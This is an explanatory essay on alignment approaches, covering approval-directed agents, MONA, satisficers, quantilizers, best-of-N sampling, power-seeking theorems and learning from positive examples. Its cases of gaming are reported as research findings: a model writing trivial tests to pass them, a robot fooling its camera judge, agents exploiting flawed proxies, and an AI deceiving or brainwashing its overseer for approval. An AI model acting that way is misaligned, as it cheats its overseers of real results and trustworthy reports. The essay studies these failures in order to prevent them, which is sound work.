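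Relying on Hugh's judgment limits an AI like Arthur less than it may seem, because Hugh doesn't have to rate the actions himself. Arthur can instead predict what Hugh would say if he had hours for each decision, powerful computers and many assistants. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer for a more capable successor.

Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 for crossing safely, 0.999 for a detour and 0 for a collapse, Arthur takes the detour.

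Christiano expects this kind of AI to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will just do sloppy work, and Hugh can correct him. Christiano also argues on Arbital that an AI needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to predict that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. He expects an AI that starts out roughly right to ask the user what to do and not manipulate them, which will eventually correct its other mistakes. Yudkowsky objected that the AI might form a theory such as "people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility", get the utility wrong and conclude that it should kill the user. Christiano thought this would be a comically bad prediction, and that the question was how hard it would be for an AI to recognize this.

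In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces actions that lead to reward later. Under MONA, the AI learns only from the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. It therefore has no incentive to set up a later reward unless the overseer can already see the point of the step. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. These were trivial to pass, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the reward used in training but did much better on the separate tests, although nobody had tried to detect the cheating.

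This is good evidence that limiting an AI to plans its overseer understands can prevent some harm that the overseer would miss. But the experiment had only two steps. MONA also doesn't stop an AI from earning undeserved approval with a single action, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and it keeps the AI from learning excellent plans that the overseer can't understand. Current systems can do only limited damage, so Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for them.

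Byrnes returned to Christiano's proposal in 2026, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. He had never believed in Christiano's training methods, iterated distillation and amplification, but thought the idea of approval might be worth saving. An AI that tries to get a high rating from Hugh has a reason to deceive or brainwash him. If the AI instead judges each plan by what Hugh, as he is now, would think of it, a plan to brainwash him would rate poorly. Byrnes sees something similar in people. Someone who is proud of being honest because a person they admire values honesty usually won't want to win that person's approval with a lie.

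Byrnes also discusses two problems that Abram Demski raised. First, nobody can check billions of plans, so the AI needs a learned imitation of Hugh, which may differ from the real one. Second, if the AI is inventing new technology, the imitation won't understand the plans any better than Hugh would. Byrnes answers "I don't know!" to the question of whether the comparison with human pride leads to a safe AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he still describes giving an AI good social motivations as an unsolved problem.

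### Which kind of generalization

Christiano distinguished an AI that must generalize "burrito" as its designers intended from one that must satisfy a burrito judge. He argued that with a good enough judge, the designers hardly need to work on conservative concepts. An AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will use it without being told to, since objects that are sure to pass earn the most reward. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the AI could neither take over nor fool with a poison unknown to its builders.

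Christiano himself relayed an example of a judge being fooled, which he heard from the researcher Chelsea Finn. A robot had learned to recognize when a block was in a slot, and then to bring about whatever it would recognize as success. It held the block far from the slot, at a point where its cameras made the block appear to be inside. Adding data on the positions of the robot's joints fixed the problem.

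Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't quite fit either of Christiano's descriptions. A conservative learner's rule only has to stay inside the intended concept, not match it exactly. If it accepts the primes from 3 to 19, it makes no false positives whether the user meant those primes, the odd numbers from 3 to 19 or all odd numbers. Staying inside the concept is much easier than finding the right rule, which explains why Yudkowsky thought that generalizing from sample burritos would be simpler than defining an ideal criterion. But if the user meant "primes from 3 to 19, except 7", the learner will accept 7, and none of the seven answers showed that it was excluded. Christiano's doubt about intended generalization then applies again, because someone or something has to find the exceptions.

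Christiano thought that experiments could show how much of this an AI would learn without special help. Yudkowsky worried that they might not settle the matter in time. A small system could pass every test of a concept because the test cases resembled the training cases. In his view, passing would not test the most important assumption, that a superhuman AI would also apply the concept correctly in situations very different from its training.

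## The middle view: satisficing and quantilization

An AI might need neither a complete criterion nor a reliable concept learned from examples if it pursues an imperfect criterion only mildly. People often decide this way. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people can process only so much information, so they look for a decision that is good enough rather than the best one. He called this *satisficing*. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) describes a person examining options one after another and comparing each with an aspiration level, the result the person would consider satisfactory. In the standard definition, used in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018), the search ends at the first option above that level. People may lower the level when satisfactory options are hard to find and raise it when they are easy to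 find. They may also change how many options they are willing to look at.

Simon saw satisficing as a way to save effort. It appeals to AI safety researchers because proxy goals tend to fail at the extremes, and an AI whose goal is to make nine paperclips seems to have no reason to go to extremes.

### Reaching a modest target by extreme means

Armstrong objected in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that such an AI might turn itself into a maximizer, an agent that gets as much as it can. His example is an AI that aims for an expected number of paperclips of at least 9, which it reaches if it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximizer in its place would always make the choice with the highest expected number, so it would never fall short of the satisficer's expected number. If the AI can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be an easier way to reach 9 than working out a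 complicated plan.

One reader supplied a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected number is $\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 9 = 8.5$. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect $\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 9$, which meets her target.

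Other readers pointed out that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no need to change. They are right, so "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for such cases. But the satisficer has no reason to avoid changing either. It accepts any plan that reaches the target, including one that builds a machine to gather resources and leaves it running after the satisficer has stopped. One reader suspected that getting a satisficer to choose only safe plans would be as hard as writing a safe utility function.

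Designers could instead put the limit inside the utility function, so that the AI attaches no value to a tenth paperclip. This helps with some absurd gambles. A 1 in $10^{100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips gives 10 paperclips in expectation, which satisfies Armstrong's AI, while an AI that values only the first nine would much rather make nine. But the second AI is still a maximizer, so after making nine paperclips it can always become a little more certain that they exist by counting them again or guarding them against anyone who might take them.

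### Aiming for a range

An upper limit on the target itself avoids some of this. If an AI wants its expected number of paperclips to be between 8 and 11, it has a reason not to become a maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, works on AI designs of this kind, which he calls aspiration-based. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), a paper he supervised, gives an algorithm for them.

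The user chooses one or more metrics and a set of acceptable expected totals, called the aspiration. For example, the aspiration might be to buy ten oranges or apples, in any mixture, for at most one euro each. The AI never combines the metrics into a single score. Before each step, it works out which totals it could still reach after each possible action, then picks one action freely. If that action would move the expected total outside the acceptable set, the AI randomizes between it and other actions that would shift it in the opposite direction.

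Suppose a canteen wants an expected 100 meals. The freely chosen action leads to at least 120, and another leads to at most 90. The AI takes the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, since $\tfrac13 \times 120 + \tfrac23 \times 90 = 100$. Its new aspiration is then 120 or 90, depending on which action it took. Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure always meets a feasible aspiration, and that its computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. The proof assumes a finite environment that the AI knows completely and in which no state recurs.

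The guarantee covers only the average, so on any given day the canteen makes far too many meals or too few. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance low. Many courses of action meet the same aspiration, so the AI can also choose among them for safety. It could stay close to a default policy learned from watching people, and it could avoid states from which it would be able to make its surroundings very unpredictable if it malfunctioned. They advise against maximizing any of these safety measures too, and recommend choosing partly at random, because "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

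An upper limit on meals removes the reason to make as many as possible, but it doesn't limit how the AI gets them. It might still do something terrible to obtain exactly 100. The extra safety measures have to prevent that, and they are heuristics without a guarantee. Adding more targets could also help. One of Armstrong's readers argued that an AI with targets for hundreds of things people care about would find it hard to ruin the things left out, because so many of the things people care about depend on one another. Armstrong replied that several targets are mathematically equivalent to one, since the AI can track whichever is furthest behind. This is true, but the reader's argument rests on how much the targets cover, which doesn't change when they are combined. However, specifying targets for hundreds of things is close to writing down a criterion.

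### Quantilizers

How likely a random action is to be harmful depends on the set of actions it is drawn from. Random commands sent to a chemical plant could be very harmful, but an action chosen at random from those its operators normally take probably wouldn't be. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, built this idea into the quantilizer in 2015.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution $\gamma$, such as ordinary human behavior, a proxy score for each action, and a fraction $q$. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base distribution. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates people. As $q$ shrinks, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action that people take.

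Simon's searcher is closely related to a quantilizer. Suppose that options occur to an AI as random draws from the base distribution $\gamma$, and it takes the first one whose score exceeds a threshold. This AI is a quantilizer whose $q$ is the share of $\gamma$ above the threshold. Armstrong's satisficer has no such source of options, so nothing makes it consider ordinary plans before extreme ones.

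The safety guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of $q$, so it must multiply their probabilities by $1/q$ to make them add up to 1. An action that straddles the cutoff gets somewhat less than this, and everything below the cutoff gets 0. For every action $a$, the quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ therefore satisfies

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

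Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of an AI that just imitates the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what $c$ is or which kinds of harm to worry about. If people cause a disaster in one decision out of a million and $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer causes a disaster in at most one decision out of 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is among the top-scoring 1%.

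MIRI uses the same bound to answer Armstrong's objection. Although becoming a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice, it isn't a good way to quantilize. If people in the AI's position hand their decisions to a maximizer one time in a billion, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will do so at most one time in ten million, no matter how high that plan's proxy score is.

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a better proxy score with the same guarantee. Suppose a rule makes some action 1,000 times likelier than it is in the base distribution. All the hidden harm might lie in that action, so the lowest limit on harm that can be guaranteed is 1,000 times the base harm. Once designers fix the largest multiple they will accept, they get the best proxy score by multiplying the probabilities of the top-scoring actions by that amount and dropping all the others, which is quantilization. An AI that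 picks the action with the best combination of score and resemblance to human behavior has no such guarantee, because it may always choose something people almost never do. A training penalty for drifting from a reference model limits the drift only on average, not for each action.

### Several decisions in a row

The bound applies to a single choice, and a quantilizer that makes many choices can be much more dangerous. Suppose a human trader with a losing position doubles it 5% of the time, and five doublings in a row will ruin the firm. If the trader's decisions are independent, this happens in one of every $20^5$, or 3.2 million, sequences of five decisions. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ replaces the trader, and its proxy ranks doubling as the best move. Doubling makes up half of its top 10%, so it doubles half the time and ruins the firm in one of every $2^5 = 32$ sequences. Each doubling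 is 10 times as likely as it was with the human trader, so five in a row are 100,000 times as likely.

This compounding happens when a disaster requires several unusual choices in a row. If each decision instead carries a small, independent risk, five decisions at $q = 0.1$ raise the total risk by a factor of at most about 10.

The AI could avoid the compounding by quantilizing once over complete plans. It would list the ways people handle a whole month of trading, keep the top 10% and follow one of them. The chance of ruin would be at most ten times the human rate. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so the AI can't rank them all. The designers would also have to trust a distribution over entire plans, and it is harder to find out how people behave over a month than how they make one trade. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated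 games.

### Best-of-N sampling

A simpler method, *best-of-N sampling*, is to draw $N$ actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest proxy score. It needs only samples and a way to score them, so someone with a language model and a scoring program can do it without knowing the probability of any answer.

Best-of-N can choose an action only if it is among the $N$ draws. Each draw produces action $a$ with probability $\gamma(a)$, so the chance that $a$ appears at least once is at most $N\gamma(a)$. Best-of-N therefore makes no action more than $N$ times as likely, and its expected harm is at most $N$ times the base harm. A quantilizer with $q = 1/N$ has the same limit. This argument holds however the AI chooses among its draws, so it also covers a satisficer that stops at the first good option and examines at most $N$. Simon introduced a limit on how many options to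 examine to save effort, but it also limits expected harm.

The two methods aren't identical, because best-of-N has no sharp cutoff. With $N = 100$, its choice falls in the top 1% of the base distribution about 63% of the time and lower otherwise. In the three-burrito kitchen, where the glazed burrito has the highest rating and the lowest acceptability, the two methods compare as follows.

| Limit on how much likelier any burrito becomes | Glazed, quantilizer | Average acceptability, quantilizer | Glazed, best-of-N | Average acceptability, best-of-N |
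|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the kitchen's usual output) | 2% | 0.74 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.88 | 4% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.80 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.40 | 64% | 0.58 |

At a limit of 2, the quantilizer does better because it never serves beef, while best-of-2 serves beef whenever both draws are beef. At a limit of 50, the quantilizer's sharp cutoff leaves only glazed burritos, while best-of-50 still serves a bean burrito more than a third of the time. Both methods improve on the kitchen's usual output at moderate settings but do worse than it at the most extreme setting.

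### When quantilizing beats imitating and maximizing

In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) asks when a quantilizer has a better guarantee than an AI that only imitates people or one that only maximizes the proxy. He splits true performance into the proxy score and a hidden part that the proxy misses. He assumes that the human demonstrations are decent, meaning that their average hidden loss is at most $k$.

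Quantilizing has the best guarantee if the proxy can overrate an action by any amount but can't underrate one by more than a fixed amount. In the simplest case, the proxy never underrates anything, and a quantilizer's performance is at least its average proxy score minus $k/q$. Suppose, for example, that people average a proxy score of 10, the top tenth of their actions average 15 and the top hundredth 18, and that $k = 0.3$. Imitation guarantees $10 - 0.3 = 9.7$. Quantilizing with $q = 0.1$ guarantees $15 - 3 = 12$, but with $q = 0.01$ it guarantees only $18 - 30 = -12$. If $k$ were 1, imitation would guarantee 9 and the 0.1-quantilizer only 5. Departing from the demonstrations therefore improves the guarantee only if they are quite clean.

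The result changes if the proxy can overrate an action only by a limited amount but can underrate one by any amount. Either imitating or maximizing then has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. For example, maximizing is reasonable for an AI that can waste at most a few euros.

If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only imitation guarantees anything, because hidden benefits in the demonstrations may offset hidden harms. Suppose some factory workers skip safety checks to save time, and equally many stop work to repair hazards. The harms and benefits cancel out, so the workforce as a whole looks safe. A quantilizer that ranks workers' behavior by speed would copy the ones who skip checks and drop the ones who make repairs. This is why the earlier proof required that harm never be negative, which is a demanding condition because much of what careful people do has benefits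 that no proxy measures.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. AIs trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three. In the first task, a car between two hills was supposed to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right, so the car stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the robot fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the player trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating.

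The quantilizers did better than the maximizers every time, but they clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot task, and only with $q = 0.01$. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the one task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on all these tasks, which overstates the results. He notes that the quantilizers had to learn an approximation from recorded games, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in that approximation. Small fractions also leave little data to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four.

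### The base distribution and the fraction

Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilization to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. An apple picked at random is very likely to be fine, even though nobody has inspected it. They find this appealing but ask where a trusted heap would come from.

Human behavior is the usual choice of base distribution for a quantilizer, and language models trained to imitate human writing have made this more practical because they can easily produce samples. But such a model learns what people do in the situations they normally face, so it may be a poor guide to what a careful person would do with abilities nobody has had.

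A harder problem arises when people almost never succeed at the task. Suppose a human research plan would lead to a cure for some disease one time in a billion. To succeed half the time, an AI has to make such plans 500 million times more likely, so $q$ can't be larger than two in a billion. The bound then also allows disasters to become up to 500 million times more likely, so even a base rate of one in a million gives no protection. The AI could still be safe if harmful plans with high scores were far rarer in the base distribution than real cures, but the designers would have to know that from something other than the bound. *Quantilization*, an overview page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That description fits for tasks like this one, though best-of-N is practical enough for others.

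Demski and Garrabrant next ask how to choose the fraction. If designers know the proxy's average error on the base distribution is at most $c$, and will accept an expected error of $r$, they can set the fraction to $q = c/r$. Estimating $c$ is easier than checking an optimized plan, because people only have to examine a random sample of ordinary actions. But for rare disasters, the sample must be huge. To be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below one in a million, people would need to see about three million actions without a disaster.

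They also worry that lowering $q$ will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly all at once. This could happen in the kitchen example, where lowering $q$ from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.02 raises the average rating from 0.621 to 0.624 to 0.640 but cuts acceptability by more than half. A manager who sees only the ratings, and whose competitors are also lowering $q$, has a strong incentive to continue.

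Finally, a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers, so when it improves itself or designs a new AI, the result may be a maximizer. MIRI's reply about bizarre actions works if building a maximizer is rare in the base distribution. That is probably true for an AI that plans deliveries, but not for one that does AI research, because human researchers routinely train systems to get the highest reward they can. The designers could remove such actions from the base distribution, but they would then need a way to recognize them.

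### Power-seeking without maximizing

Alex Turner has questioned whether mild optimization removes the incentive to seek power, meaning to keep many options open. In 2021, he and colleagues showed that for most reward functions, the best policy in many environments is to stay alive and keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends this result to agents that don't maximize.

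The paper's example is a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which makes six possible arrangements. A maximizer goes left only in the two where death is worth 10. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two arrangements where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both good enough, so it survives half the time. Averaged over all six, its chance of survival is 2/3, the same as the maximizer's.

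The general result depends on the agent being retargetable, meaning that people can redirect it from one outcome to another by changing its goal. If the options that require staying alive contain $n$ copies of the options that don't, then among the rearrangements of any utility function, at least $n$ times as many favor survival as favor death. This holds for satisficers, for best-of-N over a uniform base, for quantilizers with a uniform base, and even for agents that minimize utility. An agent that always does the same thing is exempt, but it isn't very useful. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, because part of what makes a method impressive is that people can apply it to many different tasks.

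The theorem is good evidence that a threshold alone doesn't make an agent harmless. It is weaker evidence about the goals people will actually give an AI, because it counts rearrangements of a utility function and designers don't choose among those at random. It is weaker still for quantilizers, because it assumes a base distribution that is uniform over outcomes, while Taylor proposed using ordinary human actions. The difference matters because someone who drives to a random destination will usually leave town, while someone who turns the steering wheel at random won't get far. Under a human base distribution, plans to seize control of a country are extremely rare, and a quantilizer can make them at most $1/q$ times as likely, whatever its utility function. But people often seek money and influence, and a quantilizer could easily do more of that than they do.

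## What can be learned from positive examples alone

A quantilizer needs a trusted source of ordinary actions, but designers may have only a list of cases that people accept. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have studied what a learner can work out from acceptable cases alone. In their theory, these cases form an infinite set, called a language because the original examples were sentences. The learner starts with a list of candidate sets that is guaranteed to include the true one. The theory is directly relevant to whether a system can behave acceptably without first learning the criterion for acceptable behavior.

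### Naming the true set

Mark Gold described the basic game in 1967. An adversary secretly picks one of the candidate sets and shows its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member turns up eventually. After each example, the learner guesses which set it is, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always correct. Gold called this identification in the limit and proved that for many lists of candidates no learner can achieve it.

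An example with integers shows why. The candidate sets are "all integers from 0 upward", "all integers from −1 upward", "all integers from −2 upward" and so on, plus the set of all integers. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and keeps counting until the learner guesses "from 0 upward", which the learner must eventually do in case that is the true set. The adversary then shows −1 and goes back to counting upward until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", then shows −2, and so on. If the learner never makes the next guess, the adversary counts upward forever and the learner never identifies the true set. If the learner always makes it, the adversary eventually shows every integer, so the true set is all integers and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

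If the learner guesses "all integers" from the start and the true set is "the integers from −1 upward", every example will fit the guess, so the learner will never find out that it is too broad.

Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success in 1980, and *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) restates it. Every candidate must have a telltale, a finite set of its members that is not contained in any smaller candidate inside it. The number −2 is a telltale for "from −2 upward" because any candidate that contains −2 also contains every integer above it. The set of all integers has no telltale because any finite set of integers also fits inside some "from −i upward". If the set of all integers were not on the list, the learner could succeed by guessing "from the smallest number seen upward".

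Adding examples of what doesn't belong would also solve the problem. The learner could go down the list and guess the first candidate that agrees with every label, since each wrong candidate ahead of the true one would eventually conflict with some label. Positive examples alone never rule out a candidate that is too broad. For example, no number of safe burritos will contradict the rule "anything burrito-shaped", even though it includes poisoned ones.

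### Producing new members forever

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept the game but changed the learner's task. After each example, the learner must produce a member of the true set that the adversary hasn't shown yet. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always does this. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every collection of infinite sets that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The collection could include every infinite language that a computer with a fixed amount of memory can recognize.

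In the integer game, the learner can always produce a number larger than any it has seen. That number is valid whichever candidate is true, so the strategy works from the first example, even though no learner can always tell which candidate it faces. Yudkowsky expected staying inside the concept of a safe burrito to be easier than defining an ideal criterion. The theorem supports this in an abstract setting, because the learner only has to end up somewhere inside the true set.

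Most lists have no trick as convenient as counting upward. One general approach is to produce only what belongs to every candidate that fits the examples. If every candidate is an evenly spaced sequence and the adversary has shown 3 and 7, then 11 and 15 must also be valid. But if each candidate is an evenly spaced sequence plus any finite set of stray numbers, the examples so far might all be strays, so the candidates that fit them have no other number in common. Another approach is to use the first candidate on the list that fits. This fails for the same reason "all integers" did, which is that the learner will never find out if the candidate is too broad.

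Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm looks for critical candidates. A candidate is critical if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. At step $t$, the algorithm picks the last critical candidate among the first $t$ and outputs a member of it that the adversary hasn't shown.

Suppose the list is "all integers", "from −1 upward", "from 0 upward", "from −2 upward", "from −3 upward" and so on. The true set is "from 0 upward", and the adversary counts up from 0. The learner outputs the unseen member closest to zero, trying −1 before 1.

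| Step | Examples so far | Last critical candidate | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | All integers | −1 | No |
| 2 | 0, 1 | From −1 upward | −1 | No |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | From 0 upward | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | From 0 upward | 4 | Yes |

At step 4 the learner also considers "from −2 upward", which fits the examples but doesn't lie inside the earlier candidates, so it isn't critical. The same is true of every candidate further down the list, and all later outputs are valid.

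The proof that this always works has two parts. First, the true set eventually becomes critical and stays critical. Only finitely many candidates come before it on the list, and the adversary must eventually show every member of the true set, which eliminates any earlier candidate that lacks one. The earlier candidates that remain all contain the true set, so it is critical. Second, each critical candidate lies inside all the critical ones before it. Once the true set is critical, the last critical candidate is therefore either the true set or a part of it, so everything in it is valid.

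An algorithm can't compare two infinite sets completely, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm compares them up to a limit that it keeps raising. To do this, it only needs to check whether a given item belongs to a given candidate set.

If the list of candidates is finite, there is also a fixed number of examples after which the learner can make every output valid. No fixed number is enough to identify the true set, even with two candidates. If one is "all strings of letters" and the other is "all strings of even length", the learner could see a million strings of even length and still not know which is true. But it can keep producing strings of even length, which are valid in either case.

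### Validity against breadth

A system that only outputs "I am a language model" makes no false statements, but it is not very useful. Researchers therefore distinguish validity, which means producing only acceptable outputs, from breadth, which means producing a large share of all the acceptable ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm tends to lose breadth. It can never confirm that its current candidate set is narrow enough, so it may keep moving to narrower ones. In some cases, its outputs become a vanishingly small part of the true set.

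Positive examples alone are often not enough for full breadth, which means that the set of things a learner could output converges to exactly the valid ones it hasn't seen. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that for most lists of candidates, a large class of language models, including those that predict the next word, can't achieve this when the examples are random rather than chosen by an adversary. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2025) proves a similar result for the adversarial game. The learner may stop after finitely many examples and write out an infinite list of everything that remains, but on some lists of candidates no learner can get this right. In the integer game, the learner would need to find out whether the true set has a lowest number, and the adversary can prevent that. Negative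 examples help here too, as Kalavasis and colleagues show that they make full breadth achievable for every countable list.

The integers also show that greater breadth can mean making mistakes. A learner that must never be wrong can't go below the smallest number it has seen, because the true set might end there. If the adversary shows 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, this learner never produces a negative number. Another learner could guess the next number down once each time a new smallest number appears. Given the same sequence, it would produce all the negative numbers. If the true set does have a lowest number, exactly one of these guesses will be wrong. Both learners succeed under the theory's definition, but only the first would be acceptable if a single mistake could kill someone.

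Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked for less than full breadth. They put the members of the true set in a fixed order and measured what fraction of the first $N$ the learner ever produces. This fraction may keep fluctuating as $N$ grows, and the lower density is the lowest level it keeps returning to. They found an algorithm that eventually produces only valid outputs and has a lower density of at least 1/8 on every list. Later that year, their *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* raised the guarantee to 1/2, the best possible.

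The ceiling is one half because the adversary and the learner take turns, and the learner gets credit only for members that the adversary hasn't shown yet. Even if the learner knew the true set, the adversary could reach about half of the members first. A guarantee of one half therefore means that, by this measure, a learner that doesn't know the true set can do as well as one that does. If the learner produced nine outputs for every example, the natural ceiling would be 9/10.

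Real designers can't show a system every acceptable action, even eventually. Kleinberg and Wei proved that a learner can still reach a point after which all its outputs are valid if the adversary shows only part of the true set, as long as that part is infinite. If the part shown has a lower density of 20% in the true set, the learner's outputs can have a lower density of at least 10%. For example, suppose the true set is all the positive whole numbers except one odd number, and the adversary shows only even numbers. The learner can't determine which number is missing, but if it keeps producing numbers larger than any it has seen, it will eventually pass the missing number, and all its later outputs will be valid.

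A language model might produce a good share of valid text overall and still neglect whole topics or styles. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure the share that a learner produces in every sufficiently large region. When the possible outputs lie along a line, the best guaranteed share can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the candidates and the true set, and one learner can achieve the best share whichever candidate is the true set. This is not always possible when the outputs have two or more dimensions, as they do when a language model represents text as points in space. A learner that achieves the best share for one candidate may then have to do worse for another, so the designers have to decide which candidates matter most.

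These gaps amount to false negatives, so for safety they matter less than the mistakes that come before validity.

### How many mistakes come first

Generation in the limit guarantees only that the mistakes will end. The learner gets no feedback, so it can't determine when they have ended, and a long run of valid outputs doesn't prove it. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives an example with two candidates that have $n$ members in common. The learner produces shared members, which are valid under either candidate, for as long as it can. If the adversary shows all the shared members first, the learner must then guess, and the adversary can make it wrong. The learner makes only one mistake, but if $n$ is large enough, that mistake can come after a billion valid outputs.

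They show how to keep the number of mistakes small. In the simplest version, each of $N$ candidates starts with a weight of 1. An item's score is the total weight of the candidates that contain it, and the learner always produces the unseen item with the highest score. After the adversary shows the next example, the learner drops every candidate that doesn't contain it and doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that doesn't contain the learner's last output. So the more mistakes the learner has made under a remaining candidate, the more weight that candidate has.

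The total weight can never rise. Each doubling adds the weight of candidates that contain the example but not the learner's output. The learner also drops candidates that contain its output but not the example, and these weigh at least as much, because it chose the output with the largest total. Meanwhile, every mistake doubles the weight of the true set, which the learner never drops. After $M$ mistakes, that weight is $2^M$, and it can't exceed the total, so

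$$2^M \le N, \qquad M \le \log_2 N.$$

With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues also construct lists on which no learner can guarantee fewer.

For an infinite list, the maximum number of mistakes depends on how far down the true set is. If it is in position $i$, a version of the same method makes at most about $3\log_2 i + 0.7$ mistakes, or about 60 for position one million. But these mistakes can come very late. Other algorithms have better guarantees about when the last mistake happens. On some lists, though, any learner that matches those guarantees can be forced to make almost a million mistakes when the true set is in position one million, because to settle on early candidates quickly, it has to favor them over later ones.

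Nineteen mistakes would be very few for a program that suggests baby names, but far too many for one that suggests new drugs and tests them on people. A learner that must make no mistakes can produce only what every remaining candidate allows. The integer game always has such an output, but the game with stray numbers never does, so the learner would never act there.

### One correct answer at a time

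Kleinberg and colleagues adapted their method from *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on questions that have many correct answers. A math problem, for instance, can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in wording. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and then has to answer new questions, where any correct answer counts. It has a list $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate correctness rules, each specifying the correct answers to every question.

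Joshi and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations the learner needs grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log |\mathcal{R}| + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate it may have on new questions and $\delta$ is the chance that it does worse. The number of correct answers per question makes no difference. Going from a million candidate rules to a trillion only doubles $\log |\mathcal{R}|$. By contrast, a learner that takes a simple majority vote among the rules that fit may need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of rules.

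If the rules are all the possible settings of a neural network that judges answers, $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ can still be large, as high as 32 times the network's number of parameters (its adjustable numbers). For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee would require billions of demonstrations, far more than people could write. Such a learner might succeed with far fewer, but this theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

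The usual way to train a language model on demonstrations is maximum likelihood, which selects the model that makes the demonstrations most probable. Joshi and colleagues show that this can fail even with only two candidate rules. Suppose one rule accepts only answer A to every question, and the other accepts both A and B. If the first rule is the true one, all the demonstrations show A, but they fit the second rule equally well. A model can then match the demonstrations perfectly and still answer B to every question it hasn't seen. Maximum likelihood gives no reason to reject this model, although A would have been correct under both rules.

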